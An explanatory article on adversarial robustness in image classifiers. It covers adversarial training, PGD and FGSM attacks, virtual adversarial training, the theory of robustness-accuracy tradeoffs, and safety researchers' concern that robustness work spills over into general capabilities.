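# Robustness techniques that improve standard machine learning performance

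## Robustness, ordinary accuracy and the question of spillover

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are manipulated, damaged or unlike the data it learned from. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. One branch deals with attackers who alter an input to make the model fail, and the other with accidental problems such as fog, a blurred lens or a stop sign half hidden behind a tree. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of four open problems for safety research and includes both attackers and rare events under it.

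Some techniques from this work have not only made models harder to fool but also made certain models better at their ordinary task on ordinary data. Most engineers would welcome this, but it may be a drawback for researchers who want to make AI safer without making it more powerful. The size of the drawback depends on how the techniques work, where the gains appear, and whether the gains would have come anyway.

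### From average loss to worst-case loss

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable weights, written together as $\theta$. Given an image $x$, it returns a probability for each possible label. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label $y$ a high probability and large when it does not. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss on average:

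$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The goal of training is to find the weights that minimize the expected loss over examples drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody has the whole distribution, so developers minimize the average loss over a training set. They take a small batch of examples, compute the gradient (the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest), move the weights a little in the opposite direction, and repeat.

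A model can have a low average loss and still have a very high loss at points right next to the training examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would alter its answer. They always found one, and it was usually too faint for a person to notice. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled every altered image "ostrich". The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left the classifier right about half the time, while chosen changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some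 trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a near-copy that looks identical to a person but that the network gets wrong.

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated against the current model as training proceeds. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied a quick way of making the examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the whole procedure as a single objective:

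$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The goal is to choose the weights that keep the expected loss small even after an attacker has altered every example in the most damaging way allowed. The only new element is the maximum inside the brackets, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. $\mathcal{S}$ commonly contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

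The attacker solves the inner maximum by holding the weights fixed and finding the worst $\delta$, and the trainer then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to do better on the altered images. If training could bring this objective close to zero, hardly any permitted change would fool the model, whichever attack produced it. This is the formulation's advantage over defences against particular known attacks.

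For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the same gradient machinery as training but applies it to the pixels:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget. At each step it computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and shifts the pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. The method is called descent, although the loss goes up, because it descends on the negative of the loss. It reduces to the quick method of Goodfellow and colleagues when it starts from the original image and takes a single step as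 large as the whole budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two brightness levels each.

A gradient-based attack such as PGD could get stuck at a local maximum of the loss and miss a much worse perturbation. Restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images produced many different perturbations with similar loss values. A single run therefore seems to come about as close to the maximum as gradient-based attacks can get, although rare, much higher maxima could still exist. The training method also lacked a complete theoretical justification. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the worst-case input, but only for smooth functions, which these networks are not. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

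### What robustness scores measure

Evaluating an adversarially trained model requires two scores. Clean accuracy, also called standard accuracy, is its accuracy on unaltered test data. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs that an attacker has altered within the perturbation budget. Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, and its robust accuracy was 45.8%. Both figures have since risen. Among the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed under the same budget, the most robust has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

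Robust accuracy always depends on the attack. That same 2017 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so evaluating with a weak attack overstates a model's robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *RobustBench* by testing models against a fixed ensemble of attacks, AutoAttack, and publishing the results on a leaderboard. They also invited outsiders to submit results from attacks tailored to individual defences.

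Robustness to accidents is a different quantity. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\big],$$

the chance that the classifier $f$ is still right after a corruption $c$, such as snow or blur, averaged over corruptions at roughly the frequency with which they occur. Nobody picks the corruption to suit the model, so this is an average case where adversarial robustness is a worst case. Corruption is in turn one form of distribution shift, the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use.

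The standard dataset for larger experiments is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition based on it, which began in 2010. The competition version has about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012).

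ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built, applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to the validation images. Its score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption $c$, one adds up the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

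then averages over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, lower is better, and ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7. A model can improve this number just by being more accurate on everything. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error first, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected photographs for 200 of the ImageNet classes, removed those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and checked the rest by hand until they had 7,500. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classifies about 2% of them correctly. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

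Robustness benchmarks differ in how closely they correlate with ordinary accuracy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared scores across vision models and found that ordinary ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet-A, but −41.8% with robustness to PGD attacks. "More robust" can therefore mean nearly the same thing as "more accurate" or something quite separate, depending on the benchmark.

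### Why some safety researchers want to avoid spillover

Capabilities spillover is a gain in general AI ability caused by research meant to improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call it a capabilities externality. For them, general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A more capable model avoids some failures but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it, so the net effect on safety is mixed. A method that raises both a safety score and general ability therefore has an unclear effect on total risk, while one that raises only the safety score is a clearer improvement. Ren and colleagues use the term differential safety progress for technical work that improves safety properties disproportionately relative to a system's other attributes.

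One objection is that some safety problems can only be studied once systems are more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems can be studied now, and that the rest of the field will develop more capable systems anyway. But this second point also weakens the case for avoiding capability improvements, because a safety researcher who finds an improvement that others would soon have found adds little to the danger.

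The same two researchers also want safety features to have few drawbacks, because developers will weigh those drawbacks, including lost accuracy, before adding them. It is easier to persuade a company to use a defence that also raises accuracy, but the accuracy gain makes the defence more likely to spread as a capabilities technique.

The distinction has affected funding. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million call for proposals run jointly with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, excluded projects that would increase safety mainly by improving standard metrics such as accuracy. (It excluded work on securing systems against adversaries too, so it was no endorsement of adversarial training.)

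### Three tests for a reported gain

When a robustness technique raises ordinary accuracy in an experiment, the rise may have several explanations, and only some of them amount to spillover.

The first test of a gain in accuracy is to compare it with a compute-matched baseline, meaning a model trained without the technique but with the same total computation. In adversarial training, every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so seven attack steps and one weight update take about eight times the gradient computation of an ordinary update. If an ordinary model could do equally well by using that computation to train for longer or to be larger, the technique offers no advantage in accuracy over these simpler options. The choice of comparison model can also change a result considerably, even without accounting for compute. Bunzel found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models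 fell 12.0 percentage points short of the best ordinary model on average, but only 7.6 points short of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

The second test is whether the gain persists in larger models and alongside other strong training methods. Many techniques that help on small problems act as regularizers, which improve results on new data by discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely. Different regularizers may correct the same problem, in which case adding another does little. Szegedy and colleagues got a small digit-recognition network below 1.2% test error by continually mixing fresh adversarial examples into its training. Weight decay alone, a penalty on large weights, gave 1.6%, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave around 1.3%, a difference of only about ten digits in a test set of 10,000. Results from small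 models, good or bad, are also weak evidence about large ones. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every image, while wider ones did not.

The third test is whether the technique came from robustness research. Spillover requires that robustness research led to the improvement, and these methods have mixed origins. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max formulations like theirs back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began working on them in the 1930s. Szegedy and colleagues compared their training scheme to hard-negative mining, an existing computer vision practice in which a model is retrained on the examples it gets most wrong. Influence also runs the other way. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pretraining, which makes models more accurate and easier to adapt, also improved several measures of robustness. A paper's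 label is weak evidence of a technique's origin, since Ren and colleagues argue that work often counts as safety research because of who wrote it. Better evidence is what the inventors were trying to do, which earlier results they needed, and how close people with no interest in robustness already were to the same method. A technique could pass the tests of compute and scale and still involve no spillover if researchers working on ordinary accuracy were about to find it.

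## Theory of when worst-case training helps or hurts ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training penalizes a model for being sensitive to its input. Like any regularizer, this penalty can raise accuracy on new data, but it can also lower accuracy by keeping the model from using predictive information. Both outcomes occur in mathematical models of adversarial training, depending mostly on whether the features an attacker can disturb carry information that other features lack, and whether there is enough training data to find a function that is both accurate and stable.

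### The penalty in logistic regression

In logistic regression, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. The model has a weight vector $w$, with one weight per feature of the input $x$, and a constant $b$. The label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $m = y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence in the correct label. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

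Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. To lower the margin as far as possible, the attacker moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts. Feature $i$ then takes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ off the margin, and all of them together take off $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore write adversarial training for this model without any inner search:

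$$\min_{w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + \exp(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w^\top x + b))\big)\Big]$$

With weights of $(3, -1, 0.5)$ and a budget of 0.1, the worst change to an example with label $+1$ and margin 1.0 is $(-0.1, +0.1, -0.1)$. It lowers the margin by $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45$, to 0.55, and raises the loss from about 0.31 to 0.46. Random changes of the same size would raise the margin as often as they lowered it.

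Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the weights, much as L1 weight decay does. L1 weight decay adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$ to the loss, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ these weights would add 0.45 however well the model did. In adversarial training the penalty is inside the logarithm, so the amount it adds depends on the example. It adds 0.43 at a margin of −3 (where the model is badly wrong), 0.14 at a margin of 1, and about 0.001 at a margin of 6 (where the model is confidently right). A model too weak to fit its data never becomes confident enough for the penalty to fade, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training makes such underfitting worse.

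*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) proves that adversarial training is sometimes exactly equivalent to other methods of fitting a linear regression. If the model has more parameters than data points and the attacker's budget is below a threshold, adversarial training selects the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. If it has fewer parameters than data points and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, adversarial training can be equivalent to ridge regression or the lasso, two standard ways of shrinking weights. In those cases, the other methods could give the same gain in accuracy without an attacker.

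### The penalty on input gradients in deep networks

Deep networks have no such formula, but over a short enough distance the loss is nearly a linear function of the input, and the logistic argument carries over. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\rVert_1 .$$

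The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel, and the penalty is the sum of its absolute values. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the penalty is the Euclidean length of the gradient. When half of the training loss comes from clean images, the penalty has weight $\varepsilon/2$. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) had already derived this kind of penalty in the same way. In the logistic example, the approximation gives a rise in loss of 0.12, while the true rise is 0.14. The approximation becomes less accurate as the budget grows.

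The Euclidean version is much older than adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that it matches double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve ordinary accuracy, expecting models that were less sensitive to their input to generalize better.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found reasons to expect worst-case training to reduce ordinary accuracy. When they kept training networks after the training loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy could still improve, but the last few points of accuracy came with much larger gradients. A strong gradient penalty would prevent networks from gaining those points. They also proved that, at the start of training, the summed gradient grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. An image with 64 times as many pixels therefore starts with a penalty about eight times as large for the same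 $\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ that regularizes gently on small images may be too strong for large ones.

### Features that are predictive but fragile

The penalty does lasting damage if the features it suppresses are informative. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem in which no classifier can avoid this damage. A coin flip sets the label $y$ to $+1$ or $-1$, and the features follow

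$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The first feature matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the other $d$ features is almost pure noise, with an average shifted very slightly towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 noisy features and $\eta = 0.03$. Their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the average to around $-0.03y$, which makes the same classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. That shift is far too small to matter for $x_1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training brings a linear classifier to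 that accuracy, which is more than four points below the clean accuracy of the classifier that uses the average.

Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19% on this distribution. Cases where $x_1$ is misleading make up 5% of the total, so the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of them. In the other four fifths, it must follow the noisy features rather than $x_1$. The attacker can create the same conflict where $x_1$ is correct by reversing the noisy features, and the classifier will again follow them, this time wrongly. In general, a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ limits robust accuracy to $\delta p/(1-p)$. More data cannot raise this limit, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

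Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that this attacker changes the true label. Once the noisy features have moved by $2\eta$, even an ideal observer who knew the distribution would assign the input to the other class. Attacks on photographs are supposed to leave the label unchanged, and people seem to classify photographs both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues note, however, that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. The dispute is about whether photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label and that no visible feature can replace.

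Worst-case training can also permanently reduce ordinary accuracy when features differ in scale. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies tasks in which each class is a normal distribution, with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. Without an attacker, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Against an attacker with a Euclidean budget, they are $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the budget. These weights have the same form as ridge regression and discount signals that are small but dependable.

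For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The two are equally informative, and the best ordinary classifier is right 92% of the time. With a budget of 0.51, the best robust classifier nearly ignores the small feature and has a clean accuracy of 85%. If the two features had the same variance, both formulas would give the same classifier, so robustness would not reduce clean accuracy.

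Worst-case training can move a flexible classifier's decision boundary only a limited distance. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the most robust classifier with the most accurate one when both may take any shape. They proved that the two decision boundaries lie within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. The constant depends on the data, so the guarantee is weak when the classes lie close together. For classifiers learned from samples, their theorem also requires at least $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples in $d$ dimensions. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $10^{15}$ examples in only ten dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

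Developers have some choice about how much accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, which counts correctly classified inputs that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across it. The paper's training method, TRADES, balances the two. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher than that of PGD training, and its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower.

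### Harm from limited data

Adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even when accuracy and robustness do not conflict. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studied linear regression with noiseless labels, a perfectly robust true function and correct labels on every perturbed input.

Their smallest example has three weights. The true values of the first two are 1 and 0, and the training set contains the single input $(0, 0, 1)$. A learner that picks the smallest weights fitting the data gets the third weight right and sets the others to 0. Adding the correctly labelled input $(1, 1, 0)$ forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest solution sets each to one half. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. Test error is the sum of the squared errors in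 the weights, each multiplied by the variance of its feature. If both features have variance 1, the test error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second has variance 10 instead, it rises from 1 to 2.75.

The extra example was accurate, but the learner's bias toward small weights led it to fit that example in a way that raised its error on other inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this harm cannot occur if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the enlarged dataset determines every weight.

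*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) had earlier shown that a small change in the target function can reverse the effect. Its target is a staircase, flat for a short distance around each whole number and one unit higher at the next. Most data points fall exactly on whole numbers, and a straight line fits all of these. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds the line and does well, while robust training fits the flat steps it has seen and makes errors elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, robust training does better. When the researchers put every step at the same level, so that the robust function was also the simplest one, robust training did better at every sample size because it averaged out noise in the labels.

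These accounts differ on how more training data should affect the drop in accuracy. A drop caused by fragile features should persist however much data there is, whereas one caused by limited data should shrink. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added training images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped accuracy when there were few training images, especially of handwritten digits, and hurt it when there were many. Neither group had more images than the standard datasets contain, so any claim about larger datasets is extrapolation.

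Unlabelled data can also reduce the harm. In robust self-training, an ordinary model first labels a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and a second model then trains adversarially on these and the original labelled data. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the second model's clean error never exceeds the first's. On CIFAR-10, adding half a million unlabelled images to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. But ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

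### Realistic perturbations and small budgets

Real images occupy a tiny region, called the data manifold, of the space of possible pixel patterns. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles, for instance by altering background pixels that are constant in every real image. A model trained on such examples must learn to resist patterns that never appear in ordinary test data. In one set of their experiments, it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the accuracy of normal training.

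They therefore moved the attack onto the manifold. A decoder is a function that turns a short code, describing such things as font, slant and size, into an image. If $z_n$ is the code of training image $n$, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{n}\; \max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \rho}\; L\big(\theta, \mathrm{dec}(z_n + \zeta), y_n\big).$$

The attacker changes the code by up to $\rho$, and a perfect decoder turns every changed code into a realistic image. As long as the true label stays the same, misclassifying such an image is an ordinary error that could also occur on the test set. Training on the misclassified images gives the model practice on the plausible cases it handles worst.

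This raised accuracy considerably on synthetic letters, where Stutz and colleagues knew the true decoder, especially with few training images. With learned decoders, the gain shrank as the data became harder to imitate, and it largely disappeared on pictures of clothing. Training on worst-case rotations, shifts and other geometric changes restored the gain on clothing and did better than training on random ones. The method therefore depends on knowing which changes are realistic. These experiments used small networks. On CIFAR-10, training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts did no better than training on random ones. Raghunathan and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 95.0% with the worst of ten, 95.1% with random changes, and 94.6% with ordinary training.

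Pixel-level attacks may also help if the budget is small. In the two-feature example above, a tenth of the budget lowers clean accuracy by about one point instead of more than seven, and a modest regularization benefit could outweigh that loss. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a two-layer image model and finds that training with small perturbations behaves much like clean training, while large perturbations make training fail. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), adversarial training with a suitable budget raised the clean scores of two networks. The researchers chose the budget on the same validation recordings, which probably overstates the gain somewhat.

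### Hard training examples

Some recent theory traces the harm to particular training examples. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls an example hard if models keep getting it wrong during training. In their mathematical model, normal examples contain a robust feature, while hard ones contain only fragile features and a quirk that the network can memorize. They assume the quirk is a robust predictor in training but only a fragile one on new data. Adding hard examples to adversarial training then lowers clean accuracy on normal test examples and raises it on hard ones. Overall clean accuracy rises if normal examples sufficiently outnumber hard ones, but robust accuracy always falls.

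Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. In adversarially trained models, removing the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70% and raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%. Ordinary training did better in a direct comparison on the 10,000 hardest images alone, reaching 77.60% clean accuracy, compared with 19.92% for adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore seems to miss much of the useful information in hard images.

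*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) suggests one reason adversarial training can hurt ordinary accuracy. If a network already recognizes a class by one feature, learning a second always reduces its clean training error. But a half-learned feature is easy to attack, so under adversarial training the second feature may not reduce the loss overall, in which case the network never learns it.

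Using smaller perturbations on some training examples recovers part of the lost clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced the perturbations on training images very close to the decision boundary. Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that full-strength attacks on those images had been lowering clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness.

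### From theory to real models

Most of these theorems concern linear models or very small networks, and the quantities that determine whether worst-case training helps or hurts accuracy are hard to measure in large ones. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, check which are both fragile and irreplaceable, or say whether the best robust function is simpler than the one a network would otherwise learn. Another weakness is that the gradient penalty acts only at the training images, which does not guarantee smoothness at test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a large discrepancy between gradient sizes on training and test images.

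The theory also leaves out cost: a proof that adversarial training beats unregularized training does not show that it would beat a compute-matched baseline.

Results from published models do not yet settle which explanation of the harm is right. Bunzel found that recent robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did, but that the gap is still substantial and is larger on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This narrowing is expected if the harm comes from limited data and imperfect training. The remaining gap could have the same cause or be a permanent effect of giving up fragile features.

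## Small-scale experiments with adversarial training as a regularizer

Between 2014 and 2018, several groups tested whether adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy on small image datasets. It often did when the network was overfitting, that is, learning quirks of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The gains were largest for a variant that also learns from unlabelled images. On bigger datasets and against stronger attacks, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy.

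### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues had solved a separate optimization problem for every adversarial example, which was too slow for extensive training experiments. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one gradient. The attacker computes it once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

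$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This gives the exact worst change for logistic regression, but only approximates it for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, using a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can easily read the altered digits, but an ordinary network got 89.4% of them wrong.

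For training, they averaged the loss on each clean image and the loss on its altered copy:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

The equal weighting was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try any others. Each update takes about twice the computation of an ordinary one, because the network must process both images.

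"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first tested adversarial training on a digit classifier that already used dropout. Test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and stopped training when the error on adversarial validation images, rather than clean ones, stopped improving. With ordinary training, the larger network overfitted and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, it averaged 0.782% over five runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%.

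The gain is only about 16 digits when measured against the best ordinary network in these experiments, the small one, which had an error of 0.94% rather than 1.14%. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that their result was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method that used no adversarial examples. All of these networks received the pixels without information about which ones were neighbours. Mądry and colleagues used ordinary training on a small convolutional network, whose design does use the arrangement of pixels, and got an error of 0.8%. A better design could therefore give about the same accuracy as adversarial training.

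### Random noise as a control

If random changes to the images help as much as adversarial ones, the attack is unnecessary. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that neither random noise nor L1 weight decay reproduced the effect of adversarial training. They found that strong weight decay stopped the network from fitting its training data, while weaker decay brought no benefit. Their figures for noise measure robustness, so they are not evidence about clean accuracy. Networks trained with noise of the same size as the adversarial changes still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the type of noise, compared with 17.9% for the adversarially trained network.

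In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) did measure clean error in a similar comparison on MNIST. Their ordinary network had an error of 1.11%, and adversarial training with the same kind of limit on the perturbation as Goodfellow's lowered it to 0.79%. Random perturbations lowered it to 0.84%, more than four fifths of that reduction. The random control also penalized the network for changing its prediction when the image changed, which may be why it did so well. Adversarial training with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation lowered the error to 0.71%, and their own method lowered it to 0.64%.

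### Virtual adversarial training

That method is virtual adversarial training (VAT), which *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda et al., 2015) had introduced two years earlier. Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label because the attacker tries to raise the loss on that label. In VAT, the attacker instead tries to change the network's prediction as much as possible, whether or not it is right. VAT therefore also works on unlabelled images, which makes it suitable for semi-supervised learning, where developers have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

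Let $p(\cdot \mid x, \theta)$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible labels of image $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \hat\theta)\,\big\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta, \hat\theta)\big),$$

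and the penalty for the image is

$$R(x, \theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \hat\theta)\,\big\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta^{*}, \theta)\big).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the current weights, held fixed, so the prediction on the clean image serves as a temporary label. Training moves the prediction on the altered image closer to that label. The full objective is the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus $\alpha$ times the average of $R$ over all images, labelled and unlabelled. Miyato and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1 in their benchmark experiments and tuned only $\varepsilon$.

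"Virtual Adversarial Training: A Regularization Method for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning" illustrates the effect of its penalty with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the decision boundary ran through groups of points that belonged together. The penalty was high there because moving a point slightly changed the prediction. Training therefore pushed the boundary into the empty space between the groups, and each group took on the label of its few labelled members. This only helps if the true classes form groups with gaps between them.

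The fast gradient sign method cannot find $\delta^{*}$. With no perturbation the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues used the curvature instead. For small perturbations,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The worst perturbation then has length $\varepsilon$ and points along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has more than nine million entries, so computing it for every image would be far too slow.

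Power iteration finds the direction without computing $H$. It starts from a random direction $d$ of length 1 and repeatedly replaces $d$ with $Hd$, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of $d$ along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 1, and $d$ starts with equal parts along both eigenvectors, the ratio between the parts is 10 to 1 after one step and 100 to 1 after two. We can approximate $Hd$ with one backward pass through the network, which computes the gradient of the divergence a tiny distance $\xi$ from the image in direction $d$. This gradient is about $\xi Hd$ because the gradient at the image itself is zero.

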